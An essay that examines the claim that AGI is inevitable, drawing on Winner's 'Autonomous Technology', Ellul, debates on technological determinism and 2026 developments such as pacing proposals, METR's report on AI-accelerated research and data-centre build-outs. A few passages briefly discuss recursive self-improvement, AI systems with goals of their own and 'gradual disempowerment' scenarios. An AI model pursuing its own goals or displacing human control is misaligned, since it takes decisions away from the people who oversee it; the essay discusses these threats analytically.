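# Autonomous Technology and the Claim That AGI Is Inevitable

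## The claim that AGI is coming regardless

Many people who build, fund or warn about advanced artificial intelligence believe that it will arrive whatever anyone decides to do about it. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed the first part of that belief, that the technology is coming, when he said, "Superintelligence is arriving." He meant AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field, as A News explained in *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

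The belief matters because, if advanced AI is coming regardless, there is no point in asking whether to build it or who should decide. People can only prepare, by making the systems safe, guarding against misuse and helping those who lose their jobs. In the same post, which Raj (2026) quotes at length in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang complained of "lazy thinking" in his own industry, where people assume that superintelligence is inevitable and "the only problem to solve is how to do it safely". A day later, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable". Wang expects superintelligence soon and reports that colleagues think nothing can prevent it, but he disagrees with them.

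The economics writer Noah Smith comes much closer to holding the whole belief. On his blog, Noahpinion, he wrote that "if an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Smith isn't sure that one is possible, but he expects it to happen if it is, for political reasons. He thinks that sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely. That is a prediction about people, so knowing how AI systems work gives nobody special authority on it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue more broadly that disputes over whether AI will transform society, even among engineers, are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time.

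### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Fisher and Severini say they have no very precise definition in mind, and use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, defines it more strictly as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one, so people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

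Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, a more demanding standard than AGI. Many people expect AGI to lead to it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help.

The laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They are large businesses, so the word "laboratory", which suggests a university, is a little misleading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

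Safety advocates argue publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that this risk should shape policy or research. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023, is one of the best known. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. Some of the people who run AI laboratories give similar warnings, so the two groups overlap.

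One of them is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. People now call this "pacing" AI development, or "pacing the frontier". Governments, or the laboratories themselves, would deliberately slow AI's improvement, usually to give time to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, as The Indian Express reported, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it. Some politicians want to go further. The American senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright.

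A person can support pacing and still think AGI is inevitable, because pacing concerns how fast AGI arrives, not whether it does. On Noahpinion, Smith plays down the value of pacing. He estimates that halving the rate of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Safety advocates might reply that two to five years is a lot of time for research, but Smith thinks the research wouldn't help because an intelligence explosion would immediately outpace it.

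### How fast AI moved in 2026

Rapid progress in AI makes the belief that AGI is coming harder to dismiss. Two events from November 2026 illustrate the pace.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with an unreleased version of Claude. By his account, summarised in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026), he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step.

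Claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis are common and usually wrong, so the checking matters here. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of it is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it down in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Finally, several independent programs went through the proof itself and accepted it. Understanding is another matter. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, and in early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still hadn't decided whether to pay. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as Forshaw (2026) reports in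 *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

It is debatable how much we can infer about AGI from this. Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a machine can check the answers, which lets the system practise thousands of times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research has the same property and that AI will make similar progress there. Wang thinks raw intelligence is no longer the obstacle in any field, but that specialist know-how, practical infrastructure and experiments still are. Those are a large part of most people's jobs.

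The other event was a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems and studies their risks. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing staff, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the change, perhaps 80 percent. Human researchers still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

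This result calls for caution because the scores come from Anthropic's own index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. Staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. Progress had only roughly doubled, so either the staff were overestimating or much of the extra output made little difference to the models.

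Two months before METR's report, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Noahpinion that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain would require exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the publicly released models alone could support a case for a roughly constant rate, apart from one jump, but he thinks the case fails once the unreleased models are included. If he is right, people disagree partly because most of them haven't seen the unreleased models. The public models are also getting harder to judge. In METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and are becoming harder to measure.

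Even if the fastest estimates are correct, they are evidence about when AGI might arrive if the laboratories carry on, and little evidence about whether it would arrive if people tried to prevent it. Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that it would probably go very badly, but he also writes, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

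### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that AGI is coming and nobody can stop it, they may be relying on any of three ideas.

- Technological determinism is the view that technology is the basic condition of social life and the main source of social change. It is a claim about effects.
- Autonomous technology is the view that technological development has escaped human direction. It is a claim about control.
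- Inevitability, in this setting, is the claim that one particular technology will arrive whatever people decide.

AI researchers call an agent autonomous when it carries out tasks without supervision. In "autonomous technology," the word instead describes the course of technological development as a whole, so it would apply just as well to a society whose machines were all steam engines.

The example of the car shows that someone can accept one of these ideas and reject the others. Imagine a town planner who thinks the car did more than any government to shape the modern town, because it made distant suburbs and out-of-town shops practical. She is a determinist about cars. But she also knows that governments paid for the roads, taxed the fuel and set the speed limits, so she denies that the car was ever outside human control. She may also think that the car could have remained a toy for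 the rich if the money had gone to trams and railways, in which case she denies that its widespread use was inevitable.

Her neighbour might hold only the last claim she rejects. Once engines were small and light, he says, somebody was bound to put one on a carriage, but what happened next was up to people, which is why Amsterdam and Houston look so different. A third person might say that nobody chose the car-based town. It grew out of millions of purchases and thousands of road schemes, each sensible on its own, with no one directing the total. This third person believes that development escaped control, but she doesn't have to believe that it could only have ended where it did.

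People combine the three ideas about AI just as freely. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes, says there is "no risk superintelligence is coming". She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software, so she rejects both inevitability and the loss of human control but is still worried. In 1983 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asserted that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, was bound to come. Fisher and Severini note that he was less sure of the technical process behind it, which he said nobody could yet predict and called "not important".

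Ten years later Vinge did offer a mechanism. He argued that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. In this argument, a claim about effects (the advantage would be enormous) supports a claim about control (nobody can hold the competitors back), which supports a claim about arrival, so the three are easy to confuse. But the advantage might be smaller than people think, or the competitors might agree on limits. Even if nobody can direct technological development, it could stall or lead to something other than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence influenced many safety advocates, wrote that Vinge's conclusion holds only if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but neither was guaranteed.

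Unlike a prediction of a comet or an eclipse, a prediction of AGI can affect whether the event happens. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to get there first. A company or government that thinks AGI is coming anyway has a reason to try to build it before its rivals do, which makes AGI more likely. Its progress can then be taken as evidence that the belief was right.

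### Winner, Lukács and the question

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined how something that people make can come to look like something that merely happens to them. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he used the title phrase as a general label for every view on which technology has escaped human direction. He asked what in the ordinary working of large technical systems makes such views so persuasive, without supposing that machines have a will of their own.

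Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist philosopher who did his most influential work in the 1910s and 1920s, used the term "second nature" for the social world as people experience it when they mistake human-made arrangements for fixed laws.

Winner's work is relevant to whether anyone is directing the development of AI, and Lukács's to why it might look as if no one is, even when particular people are making the decisions. Both are relevant to the questions Wang's complaint about his own industry raises. In what sense, if any, is AGI inevitable, and does calling it inevitable take the decision away from the public before they have considered it?

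## Winner's definition of autonomous technology

Winner took the phrase "autonomous technology" from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *La Technique* (1954) was published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Ellul used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have worked out rationally and made as efficient as possible, in every field of human activity. These include lathes, filing systems, advertising campaigns and ways of interrogating prisoners. Ellul's critics complained that a definition this wide has little to do with the English word "technology". Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, disagreed, because English speakers had come to use "technology" just as widely, although Webster's dictionary had still defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts.

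Ellul thought that modern technique has traits that older tools and crafts lacked. One is automatism, which means that once people can show that a method is the most efficient one available, the decision to use it is effectively made. In his example, when surgeons learn to perform a previously impossible operation, nobody chooses whether the operation should exist. Another is self-augmentation, which means that technique grows without anyone planning it, because each advance supplies material for others, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Ellul believed that this growth is geometric, and that at any given moment almost anyone with up-to-date training could take the next step, so it hardly matters who does.

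Techniques also link together. A factory that mass-produces goods is useless without techniques for transporting them, selling them and managing the workforce, so a society that adopts one soon adopts the rest. Technique is universal, in that it spreads to every country and every part of life. It is also autonomous, by which Ellul meant that no outside standard governs it, whether moral, political or religious. He never denied that technique needs people, but he thought that "literally anyone can do the job" after some training.

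Ellul made these claims about the sum of all techniques, which he called the ensemble. He accepted that any particular technique can run into barriers, and he knew that governments fund some research and not other research, but he thought such choices make no difference to the whole. AGI is one technology, so Ellul's account gives no reason to think that it in particular must arrive, even to a reader who accepts all of it.

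### A label for many complaints

Winner calls Ellul's book the starting point for his own questions, but he also thinks it is often wrong. Ellul treats science and technique as the same thing, although they remain largely separate enterprises. He describes technical knowledge as accumulating in a straight line, whereas historians of science find conflict and abrupt changes of direction. He also ignores the difference between inventing something in a laboratory and putting it to use. This last mistake is serious for a theory about control, because the period between invention and use is one point at which people can reject a technology.

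Winner therefore keeps the phrase only as his "general label" for any complaint that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". The label covers Ellul's doctrine, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's warning that people are becoming the servants of the machine they built to serve them, and the biologist René Dubos's remark that technology cannot escape human control in theory but is doing so in practice. Using it does not commit Winner to any of these views. He finds the idea "patently bizarre" on the surface but wants to know why so many sensible people have held it.

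The complaints are about different things. Some people mean that technical change keeps remaking the world around them. Others mean that big systems, such as weapons programmes, seem to grow by themselves, and still others feel tiny beside apparatus they have to use to live. Someone could easily be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. So when Winner imagines a reader asking whether he really believes technology is out of control, he says he can answer only for one complaint at a time.

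The definition also depends on what "technology" refers to. Winner thought the word had come to mean so many things that it was in danger of meaning nothing, so he divided it into four meanings.

- Apparatus is the physical devices: tools, machines, appliances, weapons.
- Technique is what people do in a technical activity: skills, methods, procedures, routines. This is much narrower than Ellul's technique.
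- Organization is any social arrangement for rational, productive purposes, such as a factory, a bureaucracy, an army or a research team.
- A network is a large system that joins people and apparatus over great distances.

This division helps in assessing the claim that nobody can stop AI. AI's apparatus is mostly chips in data centres, which have physical locations and use electricity. Its technique is the know-how for training models, much of which researchers have already published and nobody can take back. OpenAI and Anthropic are organizations, with directors, shareholders and legal duties. The network includes chip factories, power stations and many users. A person could reasonably think that the know-how has escaped everyone's control but that a government could still switch off the chips.

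Winner uses Immanuel Kant to explain the irony in calling technology "autonomous." For Kant, a free will is autonomous because it obeys moral laws that it gives to itself. A will is heteronomous when outside laws rule it, in particular the deterministic laws of nature. People are ordinarily seen as autonomous and their tools as heteronomous, because tools obey an outside law, the human will. Calling technology autonomous means that tools no longer obey human will, which leaves the position of that will in doubt.

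Ellul drew the bleakest conclusion, that human beings can have no autonomy if technique has it. Winner describes this as a one-for-one exchange. It works only if control is a fixed quantity, so that people lose whatever technology gains. That is a strange assumption, because a farmer who buys a tractor has less say over some things, such as fuel prices and repairs, but more say over others, such as when to plough. Winner doesn't endorse the exchange, but he thinks the question of autonomous technology is really the question of human autonomy, seen from an unusual angle.

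### The loss of mastery

People complain that something is out of control only if they expected to control it. Winner argues that in the West this expectation has always been unusually strong. Aristotle classed slaves and tools together as instruments, and thought that masters could do without slaves only if shuttles could weave by themselves. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experimental science in the early 1600s, thought it vulgar to seek power within one's own country, more dignified to seek it for one's country, and noblest to extend the human race's power over the universe. Both writers treated the relationship between people and things as that of master and slave, and left out other political ideas such as participation and consent. It follows, though Winner doesn't put it this way, that some of the alarm about runaway technology may come from expecting it to obey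 like a slave, which leads people to see revolt in what they would call a nuisance if they expected less.

Winner finds three beliefs behind the expectation: that people know best what they have made, that they firmly control it, and that it is neutral, so that the good or harm it does depends on how they use it. All three sound like common sense, but he thinks modern experience has undermined them.

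People no longer understand their technology, because knowledge has become so specialised that each person grasps only a fragment. Outside their own field, experts are as ignorant as anyone else. One sign of this is how helpless most people are when something breaks. Winner thinks that when people in this position say technology is out of control, they often mean, "I do not understand what is happening around me." He was writing mainly about users, but the engineers who make AI have the same problem. They train a model instead of writing out its rules, and they often can't explain why it gives a particular answer.

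Losing understanding is different from losing control, however. Most drivers don't know how a gearbox works, but they can still control the car. As examples of lost control, Winner points to systems that seem to expand by their own momentum, such as motorways, power grids and weapons, and to innovations with unintended side effects. He also mentions cybernetics, the science of control and communication. Engineers needed a second layer of sophisticated technology to coordinate the networks they had already built, and in 1977 he doubted that this layer would succeed.

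Winner argues that technologies are not neutral, because they favour some purposes and frustrate others. Few people would say that industrial machinery was neutral toward the highest ideals of medieval society. He also argues that people stop judging their tools by their own purposes. They restate a purpose in terms that the system can handle and lose something that mattered, a process he later names reverse adaptation. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, was among the technocrats who found that their enormous technical systems could not do the basic jobs they had built them for, such as winning a war or rebuilding cities.

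Winner's evidence is mostly testimony. He draws on novels, memoirs, social theory and conversation, and remarks that he has never met a bureaucrat or an expert who didn't complain of having no real power. The sense of powerlessness is very common, but it is harder to say whether the people who report it really are powerless, and those near the top of an organization have a motive to understate how much they could have done.

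### What Winner doesn't claim

Winner doesn't think machines have wills. Novelists and film-makers often give them wills, and he reads these stories as symbols. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people who live underground depend on a Machine for everything and end up worshipping it. Winner interprets the Machine's apparent life as human life and effort that people have put into it and no longer direct.

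Winner is harder on writers who take the idea literally. Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction author, welcomed the prospect that intelligent machines would replace the people who made them. "The Tool we have invented is our successor," he wrote. Winner answers that Clarke and others like him begin with categories in which technologies evolve and human beings merely carry them along, so it is no surprise that they conclude human beings don't count. Some forecasts of AGI are open to the same objection. A chart that plots test scores against dates leaves out everyone who could decide to stop, so its trend line shouldn't persuade anyone that progress is unstoppable.

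Winner also does not think that any outcome has to happen. He rebuilds Ellul's self-augmentation out of three conditions: people everywhere want new techniques, organised groups in every technical field look for them, and existing techniques are available to combine. If all three hold, technique is sure to expand rapidly. But people could in principle stop wanting new techniques and organising to find them. Winner takes seriously the physicists and mathematicians, such as Werner Heisenberg and Norbert Wiener, who felt that they could not hold back their discoveries. Even so, he says that none of this makes outcomes inevitable "in any absolute sense".

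Winner was pessimistic in practice. In 1977 he reported that any suggestion of a slowdown in research and development was unthinkable. The chief executive of Anthropic has since suggested one, so people now at least consider the idea.

Winner also noticed that many writers describe technological change as unstoppable while insisting that people are free. Clark Kerr, who was president of the University of California while Winner was a student there, thought industrialization was good and wrote that it was "now futile" to argue against it in general. Scholars like Kerr usually reconciled this with free choice by saying that history sets the direction and people choose the details. Ellul thought the process was terrible, but he also left room for choice. He warned his American readers that things would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together and assert themselves,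 though he thought they probably would fail.

### Determinism is a different claim

Technological determinism concerns technology's effects, whoever controls it. Winner points out that every technology determines something in a weak sense, or it would be useless. A loom, for example, gives thread a definite form. The controversial doctrine is far stronger, and he splits it into two hypotheses: that technology is the basic condition of social life, and that it is the main source of social change. The first could be true without the second, just as the foundations of a house hold up everything in it but have nothing to do with most of the changes people make to the house.

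The anthropologist Leslie White is one of the few thinkers who have accepted the doctrine in full. He described culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophies on top, and held that the bottom layer determines the others.

The standard objection is that nobody can isolate technology as the main cause when climate, geography, religion, markets and politics also play a part. These factors also shape technology, since Japanese and Italian tools differ even when they do the same job. Defenders of free choice add that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to walk through it. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička still uses this image in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He takes it from the military historian Alex Roland, who points out that people choose twice, when they invent a thing and again when they adopt it.

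Winner accepts that nobody can prove the strong doctrine, but he thinks the remark about the door is too comforting. His best example is a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland, whom Winner and Pelto call Lapps. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. The herders, who had used dogsleds and skis, saw that it would speed up their work and bought their own. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people.

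The reindeer went wild. Their fertility fell sharply, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. People who had never known unemployment became unemployed or worked for wages. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became a hierarchical one, in which a family's success with the snowmobile largely decided whether it could afford a washing machine or a telephone.

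Winner keeps from determinism the idea that much of what passes for choice is adaptation to conditions set by somebody else, or by nobody in particular. Every herder who bought a snowmobile chose to buy it, but nobody chose the changes that followed. Each generation inherits technology it never picked and comes to need things, such as soap, that earlier people managed without. When a badly built supertanker breaks up and spills oil on a beach, a believer in free choice might say that society chose tankers. Winner replies, "We do not remember having been consulted."

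The Skolt case is a limited guide to AI because the herders were a small community who met a finished product from a distant manufacturer. They are a good model for the people who will have to live with AI, but not for those who build it. Pelto himself thought that determinism alone couldn't explain what he saw, because individual differences in skill and temperament had affected who did better.

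Winner ends his discussion of determinism with the economist Robert Heilbroner, who limited the doctrine to the age of high capitalism and low socialism. Heilbroner held that technology seems to drive society when people have unleashed technical change but have only rudimentary agencies to guide it. On this view, determinism is a description of weak institutions rather than a law, and stronger institutions could make it false. Winner suggests that "technological drift" might be a better name for this condition.

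In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber separated three senses of technological determinism. On the normative account, technology dominates because people have let standards such as efficiency displace moral and political ones. On the unintended-consequences account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control. On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix a single future, whatever people want. Bimber thought only the nomological account deserves the name, because the normative one is about people's attitudes and unpredictable side effects are hardly an example of determinism. By his test, most of what Winner calls "autonomous technology" isn't determinism, since people's neglect of their own purposes is a normative matter and the Skolt herders suffered from unintended consequences.

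The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, wanted to rescue "technological determinism" as a broad term. For *On Technological Determinism* (2015) he reviewed 60 works, the top 20 Google Scholar results from each of three leading journals on technology and society. He treats determinism as a family of claims that stress how far technology shapes society and how far it develops autonomously. Whether such claims hold depends mainly on the scale of the analysis. A historian who studies one invention closely will find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, while someone who compares whole societies over centuries may find that they end up in similar places.

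Dafoe also proposes a mechanism, which earlier determinists mostly lacked, and calls it military-economic adaptationism. Each country decides for itself whether to adopt a gun or a railway. But countries compete in war and trade, and those that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose ground to those that accept it, until they copy their rivals or fall under their power.

There is some evidence that rivalry between states pushes technology along. *Technological change and the international system* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) examines how states adopted technology over two hundred years. It finds that states adopt new technologies faster when power in the international system is less concentrated, and that changes in concentration come before changes in adoption. Governments' policies to promote technology also tracked their worries about rising competitors. But the push varies with political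 conditions, which is a problem for the view that technology supplies the push itself. The study concerns how fast states took up technologies, so it can't settle whether rivalry would bring AGI into existence.

People still conflate autonomy and determinism. Jedlička cites Winner for the view that technology develops more or less by itself and overpowers society, which Winner examines and only partly accepts. Jedlička himself criticises recent scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over more of the work. These scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that slows the decline, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks that real people would notice and fight back. That seems right as a criticism of the scenarios, but it leaves open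 whether those people would win.

### Kateb, Melman and the people inside the machine

Winner's book found readers in several fields. Monoskop's *Langdon Winner*, a page in an online encyclopedia of the arts and humanities, lists reviews in a history of science journal, a political science journal and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, later praised Winner in Five Books' *Autonomous Technology* for taking technology seriously as a political phenomenon when others saw only a pile of gadgets or something close to magic. He also described the book as a survey of what other thinkers had said, which is fair and partly explains why readers have found Winner's own view hard to identify.

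Winner had already included two strong objections in his first chapter. One comes from George Kateb, a political theorist who defended utopian thinking. Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop their own will and turn their makers into servants. He thought it expressed only fear and hatred of the machine, which he counted among the "stalest" emotions of modern life.

This argument doesn't apply to Winner, who doesn't believe that machines have wills of their own either. It is also a weak argument against people who do, because a stale fear can still be correct. Some safety advocates now worry about AI systems that literally have goals of their own. If they are right, Kateb was wrong about what machines could become, but people would still have decided to build them.

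Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University who studied the American military economy, raised the other, more serious objection. He was uneasy about theories in which weapons hold people captive. People may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men". He thought it more useful to identify the top decision-makers and how they exercise control, because someone who believes in a Frankenstein weapons system won't know what to do about it. In 1972 he went further, saying that writers who mystify machines help to preserve the status quo.

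A good deal of evidence supports Winner. In his memoirs, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly excused the Nazi regime's crimes by pointing to the power of unleashed technology. Winner rejects this excuse but is struck by how willingly Speer's readers accepted it. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist whom Winner thanks in his preface, complained in 1976 that even very senior managers presented themselves as innocent victims of a technology they didn't pretend to understand.

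Some critics of AI companies now make much the same argument as Melman. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, says that the danger comes from the people who control the software. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations control the leading AI research, with backing from banks, investors and government agencies. He calls this arrangement the "tech-industrial complex", a phrase he takes from Joe Biden that echoes the military-industrial complex Melman spent his career on. Other critics are less careful about saying who is responsible. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* gives the example of a video lecture that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". The title presents AI as the threat, whereas Melman would have wanted it to mention employers.

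In his reply, Winner admits that his approach is one-sided and leaves out much that is important in politics. He also grants that ideas of autonomous technology have sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He defends the approach by arguing that more direct ways of discussing technology and politics overlook some significant questions, and that it helps to start with the symptoms in their most vivid form and work toward a diagnosis.

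That is a reason to study the complaint, but it gives Melman no reason to think he is wrong about who is in control, and it does not address his worry that the idea discourages people from acting.

There is a better answer later in the chapter. In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe went to see a famous chess-playing automaton and correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside it. Winner says that Poe would probably find nobody there today, because a human being "would only gum up the works". He is summarising Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who thought that a ruling class may hold a comfortable position in the technological system without controlling it, since anyone in that position would have to follow the same course. This does contradict Melman, and it suggests testing whether different people in the same positions would act differently.

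With AI, it seems that different leaders would change the outcome, up to a point. Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down and Jensen Huang opposes him, which would be odd if the technology alone determined its course. Winner grants that a relative few make choices that bind the many, and very few laboratories are at the front of AI. But Amodei addressed his call to the whole industry, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind. In that case each laboratory is the captive of the others. Melman would be right that only people hold people captive, but he was looking for a chain of command like the Pentagon's, and rival companies don't have one. If the public replaced the head of one laboratory with someone more cautious, that laboratory would still face competition from the others.

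Melman's advice to identify the decision-makers is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out what the technology itself requires. Winner returned to that question in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, which examines the claim that technical things have political qualities. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that it requires a strict chain of command, whoever owns it. Still, it matters in practice that people are in control, because rival companies can sign an agreement, and a government can force one on them.

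## How technical systems escape direction without a will of their own

Even if people remain in control of technology in principle, they rarely use that control. Winner offers four mechanisms to explain why: technological drift, the technological imperative, reverse adaptation and the loss of agency.

Winner argues that drift and the technological imperative both depend on an actual process in the world and on people's predisposition to let it continue "with little intervention". Only the two together produce a movement in history that goes on largely without human guidance. He invites readers to send him lists of technical changes that people truly chose, and promises to agree with them. The same qualification applies to reverse adaptation and the loss of agency, though he doesn't repeat it there. So anyone who claims that a technology is out of control ought to be able to say who is letting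 it run, and why.

### Drift

Drift starts when firms and agencies each develop a technology for a limited purpose and consider only what bears on that purpose. The technologies then interact in ways that none of the people involved anticipated. Everyone involved still controls some part of the system, but hardly any institution has the job of watching the whole, so nobody controls or corrects the combined result.

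The Skolt herders chose the Bombardier Ski-Doo for its speed, but it also brought the wild reindeer, the costs and the inequality. People who mastered the machines quickly and could manage in a money economy did well. Many of those who lost out knew the old way of herding deeply, and that knowledge was suddenly worth much less. Those who took paid work had to swallow their pride as herdsmen. Winner says the Skolts "knew exactly what they were doing" from one point of view and "never knew what hit them" from another.

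Winner argues that people can't organise against a harm they don't know is coming. He is replying to the many American political scientists who would have expected the losers to notice the threat to their interests, organise, and bargain with other organised groups. In his account, by the time people find out, the effects have taken hold, and they can ask only for compensation or a bigger share of the benefits. He calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", because it begins after the horses have left. The families who had to sell their reindeer might have lobbied well against the snowmobile, but they became a group only after it had ruined them.

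People have never been able to foresee everything that follows from an action, as Winner shows with a warning from the Athenian poet and statesman Solon. But Winner denies that this excuses most modern side effects. Cities, for example, could have predicted that noise would increase and limited it before it threatened anyone's health. They didn't, because until recently hardly anyone thought of taking precautions when a new technology came into use. Winner therefore describes such effects as "not not intended", meaning that nobody planned either to cause or to prevent them.

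Winner thinks that people half want technology to escape their direction. They know that technologies usually do more than their makers intended, so they count on pleasant surprises and put up with the unpleasant ones. Anyone who asks to know the outcome in advance seems to be against progress. Winner calls this pattern a "voluntary determinism", in which technical change carries people along only as long as they agree not to ask too early where it is taking them.

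The World Wide Web is a more recent example. According to Technology and Society, laws passed under President Bill Clinton in the 1990s effectively excused the leading web companies from taxes, liability and responsibility for harmful content. Presumably, few of the politicians involved intended the scams and fabrications that followed, but the lack of safeguards was a policy that identifiable people voted for.

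Drift describes many effects of AI well. A company that sells an AI assistant to law firms may change how young lawyers learn their trade without intending to. The people with most reason to object may be students who will fail to get a first job five years from now, and they don't yet know this will happen to them. But drift poorly describes how AGI itself would arrive, because several laboratories are openly trying to build it.

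Data centre construction lies somewhere in between. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. No one chose the total, since each company sets its own budget. But each can read the others' figures every three months, so none could claim to be surprised by the total.

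### The technological imperative

While drift concerns results that nobody asked for, the technological imperative concerns what people must supply before a technology will work. Winner argues that anyone who chooses a means to a result must also provide the conditions it needs to work, and whatever those conditions require in turn. He calls these requirements "the entire set of means to the means". A car, for example, is useless without fuel, repair shops and roads.

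Some of these requirements are economic, and a new technique can create a shortage. Hearts weren't scarce until surgeons learned to transplant them. The requirements also multiply, as Winner shows using the historian David Landes's account of the industrial revolution. Textile machines increased the demand for coal and steam engines, the engines and machines required iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving all of this made railways worthwhile, and railways needed iron as well.

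The requirements take on moral force once people depend on the technology to live. If a country runs on electricity, it must build as many power stations as it needs, and anyone who objects looks malicious, stupid or mad. Governments that want to industrialise may also meet the requirements in advance. They study industrialised countries, then remake their own institutions to prepare for machines that haven't arrived.

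A technological imperative can turn a convenience into a necessity, as it did for the Skolts. At first, a herder who disliked snowmobiles could presumably have gone back to skis. A few years later, the reindeer had gone wild, and herders could round them up only with an organised force of snowmobiles.

This mechanism fits the AI build-out best of the four. Large models need chips, chips need data centres, and data centres need electricity. Oracle expects to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years and to have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese report on big cloud companies. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes, so Oracle alone would have enough for 7.5 million. At the end of September Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and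 had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't yet begun. Together these are more than five times what it plans to invest this year.

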